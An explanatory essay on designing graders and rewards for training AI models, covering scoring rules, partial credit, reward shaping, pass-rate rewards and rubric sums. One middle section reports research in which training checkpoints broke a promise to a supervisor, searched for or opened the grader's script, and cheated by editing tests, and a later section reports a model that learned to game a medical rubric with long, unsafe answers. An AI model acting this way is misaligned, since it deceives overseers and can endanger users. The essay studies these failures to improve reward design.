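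Students who grade each other's work can save effort by giving everything the maximum grade. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) analysed a class at a US university in which some students did this. Their share fell sharply between the 13th and 14th assignments, when the instructor announced a new procedure that would penalize it. This was one class, so other causes are possible, but the timing suggests students were responding to the announcement.

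An instructor can grade student graders by asking them for forecasts and comparing these with the instructor's marks. Suppose 80% of the proofs in a class include a required step, and a student has to forecast whether a particular proof includes it. The standard quadratic rule gives a score of 1 − (forecast − truth)², where the truth is 1 if the step is there and 0 if it isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so students maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. A student who thinks the chance is 80% expects 0.84 by saying so, 0.80 by claiming to be certain the step is there and 0.75 by saying 50%.

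The student can also forecast 80% for every proof without reading any of them. Suppose reading raises the forecast to 90% for two thirds of the proofs and lowers it to 60% for the rest. Reading then gives an expected score of 0.86, only 0.02 more than not reading. Hartline and colleagues report that, in practice, the quadratic rule also failed to give peer graders enough reason to work.

That failure led Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, to look for the proper rule that rewards effort most when scores must stay between 0 and 1. In this example, their solution amounts to a bet on whether the step is there. A student who bets that it is there gets 0.25 if right, one who bets that it is missing gets 1 if right, and a wrong bet gets 0.

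| Rule | Expected score without reading | Expected score with reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Bet | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The instructor sets the prizes so that students who know only the class average expect the same from either bet. Students then gain by reading, because they learn which bet to make. The instructor needs to know the class average but not how informative reading is. If the instructor doesn't know the class average, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice, since Li and colleagues show that no other rule can guarantee an incentive more than a fixed multiple of the one the quadratic rule guarantees.

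Li and colleagues show that when students forecast several criteria, the natural approach of scoring each forecast separately and adding or averaging the results can waste most of the incentive. Suppose there are ten criteria, each met by half of the submissions, and one careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each of them. If the instructor averages the ten scores, reading raises the expected score by 0.05. If students can instead choose the one criterion on which the instructor will score them, reading raises it by 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it settles at least one criterion. Li and colleagues call the second rule a maximum of separate rules. In effect, it rewards students for finding a mistake that few submissions contain.

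This does not mean that a judge should grade a model's answer only on its best criterion. The peer graders learn about all ten criteria from one reading, so it makes little difference which of them the instructor checks, but a model graded only on its best criterion could neglect the other nine. Hartline and colleagues study the case where each task needs its own effort and the best rule is harder to find. They show that one of two simple rules always comes within a fixed factor of the best rule: a capped sum of separate scores, or full marks above a threshold and nothing below it. The capped sum suits students who can expect to succeed at many of the tasks.

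Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem that sums are sufficient concerns only which behaviour scores best. Sums do badly here because Li and colleagues also consider the margin. A margin of 0.02 is enough for a student who calculates perfectly, but a judge's errors can easily hide it in a small group of answers.

### Rarity instead of effort

AI companies use the same comparison with schools. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likened the misaligned incentives of reinforcement learning to "teaching to the test". But the economists' models describe people who weigh points against the effort of earning them, and a network in training does not do this because careful answers don't tire it.

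Rare behaviours are harder to reinforce in training, because the algorithm can reinforce a behaviour only when the model produces it. If 1 answer in 100 shows the wanted behaviour, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing it. If 1 answer in 1,000 shows it, the chance is 1.6%.

A common rival behaviour can therefore become more frequent even when it scores less than the wanted one. If the update only subtracts the average score, the push on a behaviour is its share of the answers times (its score minus the average). In this example, the average score is 0.16.

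| Behaviour | Share of answers | Score | Score minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1% | 1.0 | +0.84 | +0.008 |
| Rival | 25% | 0.6 | +0.44 | +0.110 |
| Everything else | 74% | 0 | −0.16 | −0.118 |

The wanted behaviour scores highest, so the rule is incentive compatible, but training reinforces the rival behaviour 13 times as strongly. The wanted behaviour may overtake the rival later if the model keeps producing it, though this could take more training than the developer can run. Developers can make the wanted behaviour more common at the start by first training the model on worked examples.

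Other parts of the economic models carry over better. The student's limited hours correspond to the AI model's probabilities, which must add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. A teacher has to guess how students might respond to a new grading scheme, but a developer can sample a thousand answers, sort them by behaviour, score them with the judge that training will use and compare the averages. This comparison only covers what the model does now, so the developer would have to repeat it as training brings out new behaviours.

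The students in the peer-grading class seem to have changed their behaviour as soon as they heard about the penalty. Announcing a new grading rule would have no effect on a model that only past scores could change. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about graders and tests, so they might also respond to what they believe about the rule.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

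In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. High scores are not evidence of reward-seeking, since a model can behave in ways that earn reward without having any concept of reward.

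The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. They did not just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe the preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

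If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the difference between their styles measures reward-seeking. Both copies have the same scoring history, so past scores cannot explain the difference. The grader's preferences must conflict with another party's, because in early trials that gave only one party's preferences, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing.

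To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

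They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish its task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

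| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while comparisons between users, leadership and an invented European law changed little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints absorb any document better. The grader's influence clearly grew on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

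Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But cheating does not prove reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that a model could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward.

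The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no effect, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the method was responsible.

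The study does not show that models calculate like Kleinberg and Raghavan's student. Because it reversed the grader's preference completely, it shows whether a model follows the grader but not whether the model would notice the test's weight rising from 60% to 70%. It also does not distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to themselves.

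When a rubric gives honest answers the highest score, a model like the late checkpoint may answer honestly only while it believes such a rubric applies. It may also try to find out the real rule. On the team's tests for reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of attempts. A model that reads the script learns which answers the grader will accept, including any that the rule's author would have rejected.

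## Partial credit for unfinished work

Someone who gets halfway through a problem seems to deserve more than someone who leaves the page blank. Many teachers mark this way, and their students expect it. In *Q&A*, Skycak answers a teacher who gives points for each part of an exam problem. The teacher's students argue that their incorrect work deserves more credit, for instance that a mistake should lose them 0.1 points instead of 0.3. The teacher is considering marking every part as either right or wrong.

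The fairness claim is hard to dispute when a grader only has to rank papers that students have already written. But grading also influences what people write next time. Mathematics olympiad contestants, for example, train for years on past problems and learn what graders give points for.

### How olympiads mark an unfinished proof

An olympiad problem usually asks for a proof and is worth seven points. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), Evan Chen, an olympiad coach and grader who blogs as vEnhance, gives the scale that graders traditionally used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart.

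| Points | What the contestant has done |
|---|---|
| 7 | Solved the problem |
| 6 | Solved it with a tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | Left a small gap or made a mistake that is not central |
| 2 | Made a lot of real progress |
| 1 | Made some significant progress |
| 0 | Checked special cases, or written a lot without getting anywhere |

The scale skips 3 and 4 because graders first decide whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. Chen (2025) explains in *Guidance for problem captains* that a contestant's total should be roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Graders therefore often don't simply add up the points for each part of a solution. If a problem has two halves, either half alone may earn 2 points while both together earn 7, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". Several small observations may earn no more than the best one alone. A nearly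 complete proof may lose a point for omitting an easy step, even though that step would earn nothing by itself.

An additive rubric can reproduce the "2 + 2 = 7" rule with a third criterion that gives 3 points for a complete proof. Without that criterion, all seven points have to be divided among the parts of the proof. Chen has seen more and more IMO rubrics that divide the points this way, and they usually give unfinished work more credit. They look fairer because half a proof earns about half the points.

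Chen objects that contestants will adapt. Chen calls a rubric "exploitable" if knowing it encourages contestants to do anything except solve as many problems as they can. A contestant can't really understand a rubric without knowing the solution, so Chen offers another version of the test, in which the contestant has seen 100 earlier rubrics by the same person. A model in training is in a similar position. It may never see a rubric, but thousands of scores from similar rubrics have shaped it.

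One way to test whether a rubric is exploitable is to ask whether its author could safely publish it. Chen publishes the complete rubrics for another contest, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, but would hesitate to publish those of the IMO. A rubric for one 2018 problem gave a point for proving that certain numbers could not be zero. Chen's first thought was that students would now need to know that remarks like this can earn a point. Someone writing a rubric for AI outputs, such as the one for the invoice program, can imagine what a coach would advise after reading it. If the advice would be "always load the data and write out a plan, even if you can't do the rest", the rubric is exploitable.

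Chen's best example is a geometry problem that a contestant could in principle solve by brute calculation with coordinates. Alice sees that the calculation is too messy to finish in time and drops it. Bob starts anyway, gives up after five pages and writes that simplifying gives the desired result. A grader looking for merit will find some in Bob's pages, which at least show effort, but none in Alice's blank one. The IMO traditionally gives no credit for incomplete calculations of this kind. Chen defends the tradition because Alice made the better decision, and because coaches would otherwise have to teach students to begin calculations they know they can't finish.

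Both score zero on this problem, so Alice benefits only if she uses the time she saved on something else. In most training setups, a model answers each prompt separately and can't save time for another one. A rule like the IMO's can still help if the model uses the remaining space in its answer to try a better method.

### Two points or three for half a proof

Suppose a contestant can try for a full solution, with a 0.25 probability of success, or for only the easier half, with a 0.8 probability of success.

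| Plan | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Try for a full solution | 0.25 × 7 | 1.75 |
| Harvest half, if half pays 3 | 0.8 × 3 | 2.4 |
| Harvest half, if half pays 2 | 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |

Either 2 or 3 points could seem a fair reward for half a proof, but only 2 points is incentive compatible, because the contestant still does better by attempting the full proof. At 3 points, the contestant does better by never attempting the rest.

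The table assumes that a failed full attempt earns nothing. If another quarter of full attempts fail but still finish half, a full attempt is worth 1.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.5, which beats aiming for half even when half earns 3. Partial credit does less harm when people earn it while working towards a full solution. This supports Chen's advice to give points for applying a theorem to the right object and drawing the right conclusion, but not for just naming it.

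How much partial credit a grader can safely give also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a full solution earns 7 points, a failed attempt at one earns nothing, and a model that aims only for a half solution succeeds 80% of the time. For attempting the full solution to have the higher expected score, a half solution must earn less than 7 × (chance of a full solution) / 0.8 points.

| Chance of a full solution | Expected points from trying | Half must pay less than |
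|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 4.38 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.09 |

At 10%, even the strict two-point rule makes harvesting partial credit the better plan. Chen recognises this and imagines an experienced contestant who does not expect to solve the hardest problem and searches it for "easy crumbs" instead. Small awards of partial credit at least give the contestant more reason to spend that time on an easier problem, but a model has to answer the prompt it gets. Partial credit is therefore most likely to distort training on the hardest problems, where developers also most want to use it.

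Some training rewards give far more partial credit than the olympiads do. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and a total of 0.6 if it also prints anything. It awards the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests the program passes. The stages respond to common failures, such as crashing or producing no output. An ambitious program that passes every test a quarter of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 given to a single line that prints "hello".

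Chen gives no figures on how contestants respond to generous rubrics, so the case against such rubrics is based on experience and on calculations like these. People usually defend generous rubrics by arguing that low scores discourage students. Chen suggests adding an easy problem instead, so that weaker students have more chances to solve something completely. Developers can likewise add easier prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

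### Credit that cancels out

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a similar question since the 1990s, when they began adding extra rewards to help a learner reach a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm on an early failure. They rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

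Klassen reduces the problem to a short track on which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. A learner that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without changing what the best behaviour is. The designer gives every state s (the situation at a given moment) a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be higher for states nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

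F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential. On the bicycle track, the potential can rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns an extra 3 points and a step back loses 3, so going back and forth still loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

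Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Paths from the same start share the same starting potential, so if the final potential is zero, they all receive the same total extra reward, and whichever path was best without it is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this for every task.

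If a learner gets points for visiting a milestone and loses none on leaving, the reward isn't a change in potential. A learner that enters, leaves and returns gets the points twice, whereas changes in potential around any loop add up to zero. Counting each milestone only once removes the loop. In one of the original experiments, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the state recorded which flags it already had, so the potential could rise with each flag without rewarding any of them twice.

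The potential at the end of the attempt still counts toward the total. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and there is no discounting, the first ending yields 1,000 in total and the second only 110, so the learner picks the ending with no real reward. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops solves the problem, even when the attempt has only run out of time.

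### One score for a whole answer

A written answer ends wherever the model stops writing, so under this rule an unfinished answer loses its milestone points. The table shows how the invoice program would be scored if a decent start had a potential of 2 and a working program earned 10.

| Answer | On reaching a decent start | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decent start, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
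| Decent start, fails | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Decent start, works | +2 | 10 − 2 | 10 |

The totals are the same as under all-or-nothing grading, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not justify leaving a failing program with two points.

Points awarded partway through an answer could still help if the training method credited each part separately, because it would encourage the decent start and discourage whatever ruined the program afterwards. The usual form of GRPO gives the whole answer one score at the end. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the crucial reasoning step and the filler words then receive the same credit. Under such a method, partial credit that satisfies the theorem has no effect.

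*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives failed answers credit for partial progress. The method divides one worked solution to each problem into intermediate results, such as a lemma that later steps use. A judge counts how many of these results the model's answer has reached as it proceeds, and each segment of the answer earns a reward for the results it adds. An answer that reaches the final result gets full marks even if it took a different route or a shortcut.

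They prove that this reward and an all-or-nothing reward have the same best policies, provided that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. Such a policy gets full marks every time, and no collection of intermediate results can score higher. The contestant who can solve a problem only a quarter of the time has no such policy, so harvesting could score higher there. The proof leaves open what happens while a model can succeed only occasionally.

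### Problems that the model never solves

All-or-nothing grading also has a serious weakness. Suppose a task has 20 parts, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It gets all 20 right in about 1.2% of attempts, so 83% of groups of 16 answers contain no success. Every answer in these groups scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them, however much the answers differ in quality.

Fu and colleagues measured how much partial credit helps as problems get longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic mathematics problems that take roughly 8, 16 or 24 steps to solve. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after equal amounts of training.

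| Training reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Partial credit, one score per answer | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Partial credit, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

All-or-nothing grading works well on the short problems but achieves little on the longer ones. A single partial-credit score per answer helps a lot at 16 steps, but at 24 steps only separate scores for each segment help.

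The same researchers then used real mathematics problems that a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 16 attempts. Partial credit again helped more than the other methods they tried, including one that shows the model the beginning of a solution. They trained one version with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another with a limit of 8,000, then tested both with a limit of 16,000. The 4,000-token version had never finished a problem within that limit before training, so its rewards came from intermediate results. It still solved more test problems than the 8,000-token version, which had learned to guess an answer and stop early.

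This is good evidence that rewarding unfinished work can teach a model to finish, at least when the points are for steps of a real solution. The benefit is smaller on problems where the model already has some success. In another experiment, using partial credit instead of all-or-nothing grading raised the score on one set of 2025 competition problems from 35.4% to 37.9% but lowered it on another from 56.0% to 53.5%.

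All-or-nothing grading is often unrealistic for open-ended questions. If a rubric has ten criteria and a model meets each one half the time, independently of the others, only 1 answer in 1,024 meets them all. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue that a rubric's many possible scores let training distinguish bad, partial and nearly complete answers early on, when hardly any answers are good.

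A language model wrote questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge had the source passage, while the model in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had only the question. Training with the rubrics raised Llama's average score on new questions from 26.1% to 71.7% of the available points, while training on example answers raised it to only 41.8%. On tests with no rubric, the rubric-trained model gained about 8 percentage points on two sets of hard science questions and between 1 and 3 on two sets of mathematics problems.

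These results show that partial credit can train a model successfully. They do not show that it works better than stricter grading, because Bhattarai and colleagues did not train a version with all-or-nothing scores. They made one training run, and the same judge produced both the training scores and the 71.7%. The science questions have four options each, so the original model's score of about 25% was no better than guessing.

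An answer that meets eight of ten criteria may be useful as it stands, so partial credit can reflect what it is worth to its reader. A program that is supposed to find duplicate invoices but never finds one is useless however well it begins, so giving it partial credit is justified only if doing so leads to working programs later.

### Counting passed tests

Programming problems allow a direct comparison of partial and all-or-nothing credit, because developers can score a program by the share of tests it passes or give it a point only if it passes them all. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three open-weight models both ways and kept the other settings the same. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. The table gives the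 percentage of new problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
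| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first model learned faster at the start with partial credit, but the advantage disappeared as training continued. Over 16 attempts, scores were about two points higher with all-or-nothing grading in every comparison. The differences are small, but there is no evidence in the table that partial credit helped in the end. It also did not enable the first model to solve new problems, since on 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the model could find a solution or neither could.

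In one problem from the study, a program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the *other* numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided the result by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, although its method could never work on large grids. Another program used a sound method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the share of tests passed therefore encouraged the first method and discouraged the second, which needed only a small repair.

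Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no program in the group had passed every test, and had a language model sort the failures into near misses and dead ends. In 225 of the problems (57%), the scores encouraged at least one dead end and discouraged at least one near miss. The researchers also simulated a single training update on each group and found that, on average, it made a known correct program almost no more likely, because the effects of different failed programs largely cancelled out.

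The sorting depended on a language model's opinion of which programs were easy to repair, but the simulated updates did not, and they support the same conclusion. These results probably differ from those of Fu and colleagues more because of what earned points than because of how many points were given. Their judge gave points for steps of a correct solution, while a program can pass most tests without containing any such step. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

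Mathematicians' marking schemes might give better partial credit for proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts grade 435 proofs by language models on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. They gave the experts a marking scheme for every problem because partial credit is highly subjective and inconsistent without one. Consistent marks would be a better training signal, but a model could still exploit a scheme even if every grader applied it the same way.

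### Reducing partial credit as the model improves

If partial credit mainly helps early in training, a developer can use it then and withdraw it later. Li and colleagues tried this with their first model, rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 of 768 training steps and only complete success after that. The model solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt and 57.8% with sixteen, about the same as with all-or-nothing grading throughout. The switch avoided the loss that came with permanent partial credit, but early partial credit brought no lasting gain. They also describe DELTA, a 2025 project that used the same sequence on synthetic tasks to help models discover algorithms. Early partial credit may be more useful there if the model would otherwise never succeed.

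The best time to switch from partial credit to all-or-nothing scores depends on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one complete success. At 20%, 97% do, so the model can learn from all-or-nothing scores on almost every prompt. Because prompts differ in difficulty, a developer could also switch one prompt at a time and give partial credit only in groups where every answer fails. Waiting too long is risky because if the model has already learned to collect partial credit and hardly ever attempts a full solution, withdrawing that credit again leaves it with groups where every answer scores zero.

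A developer can also measure how much credit unfinished work should get. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the reward a perfect learner could still expect from there, which for an all-or-nothing task is the learner's chance of finishing. Fu and colleagues used a similar idea to choose instructions for their judge. They gave the model increasingly long beginnings of a worked solution, recorded how often it succeeded, and checked whether the judge's count of intermediate results rose with the success rate. The instructions they chose matched the success rates better than an ordinary rubric prompt, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.77 respectively.

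For the invoice program, the developer could have the model continue many times from the decent start and compare the results with attempts from scratch. If 6% of the continued attempts work and 1% of the attempts from scratch do, the start adds five percentage points to the chance of success. That is worth half a point out of ten, a quarter of what the grader gave. Once the model nearly always finishes from scratch, the value of a decent start will be close to zero by this measure.

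## Adding up points across criteria

Most answers have several merits and a few faults, and a fair-minded grader wants to count them all. If an essay is clear, well organised and mostly accurate but misses one important issue, giving it no points seems harsh. Additive rubrics fit this intuition, because an answer that fails one criterion loses only that criterion's points.

The drawback of adding up points is compensation, which means an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. An answer can meet nearly all of its criteria and still be bad if the one it fails matters more than the rest together.

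### Nine merits and a missing ambulance

Suppose somebody describes the symptoms of a heart attack to a chatbot, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The decisive one is whether the answer tells the person to call an ambulance. The other nine cover possible causes, hospital tests, a clear layout and so on. Answer X never mentions an ambulance but meets the other nine. Answer Y says to call one and meets five of the others.

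| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all ten criteria | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Two groups of five, each worth 0.5 if complete | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add up all ten, but give 0 if the ambulance is missing | 0 | 0.6 |

X is dangerous, yet its total score is well above Y's. If X and Y were the only two answers in a group, the update would make answers like X more likely and answers like Y less likely.

Only the veto puts Y ahead of X. Under the second rule, Y completes the group that contains the ambulance and X completes the other, so they tie and the model learns nothing. Y was also lucky to tie, because if it had one merit fewer in the first group and one more in the second, it would complete neither group and lose to X by 0.5 to 0.

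The rubric's author could give the ambulance criterion more weight. If the other criteria each have weight 1, it needs a weight above 4 for Y to beat X. Longer rubrics require a larger weight. With 30 criteria, if X met the other 29 and Y still met only five of them, the weight would have to be above 24. Criteria with equal stated weights can also add unequal amounts to the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen because a judge may separate met from unmet criteria correctly but by a wider margin on some than on others.

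Yazdani, Souri and colleagues point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that a sum also hides which criteria an answer met. In the ambulance example, 210 combinations of criteria add up to 0.6, and 84 of them leave out the ambulance. Their alternative, borrowed from the statistics of exams, estimates quality from the whole pattern of met and missed criteria, taking into account how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. On hard criteria in medicine and science, models trained this way scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on the usual sum.

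### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) describes a training experiment in which a model learned to write answers rather like X. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical prompts with checklists of typically 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge from ByteDance's Doubao family checked every criterion, and the weighted sum served as the reward for 300 steps of GRPO. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

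They then used HealthBench to measure the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria.

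Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage, which papers on rubric training usually report, would have concluded that the model had improved.

The trained model answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. In comparisons with a clear winner, two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

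Length is the obvious explanation, since the trained model's answers were four times as long. The researchers tested this and several other explanations by changing one thing at a time while still adding up the points.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
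| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a strong pull towards the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness, though the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria while removing the weight from formatting and duplicates did not help either. The strong pull restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from changing much.

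The choice of judge doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores than DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, but the two ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who checked the model with such a judge would therefore have underestimated the damage.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate a published collection of answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates. The copy's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage matched that of the best rubric-trained model. Using rubric scores to choose answers to imitate did not cause the same harm, although the copy did worse on some tests outside its training, including one of hard science questions.

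### Testing a rubric by editing answers

The researchers could see the problem before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them to mimic what trained models do, and measured how much each edit changed the reward. The table shows these changes, in hundredths of the maximum reward, for the sum and for two alternatives described in the next part.

| Edit | Sum | Grouped criteria | Groups with failure clauses |
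|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Harmless rewording changes the score by about one point, so a smaller change is weak evidence that an answer got better or worse. When points are added up across criteria, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by no more than that, while adding the name of a disease or a test raises it by seven points. An answer with both changes would score about six points higher than the original. It loses no points for naming an unnecessary test because no criterion forbids it.

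A physician who wrote a criterion such as "describes whiplash as a common injury" probably wanted an explanation that would help the patient. When the grade is a sum of points, a bare mention often earns as much as that explanation. Giving the right advice about an emergency takes medical judgment that a small model doesn't reliably have, but it can list conditions with almost no errors. The advice and the list may be worth the same number of points, so training leads the model to write more lists.

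Anyone with a judge and some sample answers can run this test in an afternoon, before paying for a training run. But it only detects exploits that somebody thinks to try, and it measures the reward for a single edit, not what the model will do after hundreds of updates.

### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. An answer therefore cannot make up for a failure by adding material that meets the group's other criteria, as it could if points were summed.

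Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. If the model meets the criteria independently of each other, then raising the chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected score at the rate

(the group's share of the total weight) × (the chance of meeting all the others in the group)

With ten equal criteria, the rate under a sum is always 0.1. With two groups of five, it is 0.03 if the model meets each of the other four criteria in the group half the time, and 0.33 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Meeting a criterion therefore adds almost nothing to the score when the model misses most of the group, and adds a lot when that criterion is the only one missing. The two rules give the same rate when the model meets each of the other four about 67% of the time.

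If an answer has already failed a group of criteria, removing something else from that group doesn't lower its score further. This may explain why deleting the key advice lowered the score so little even with grouped criteria.

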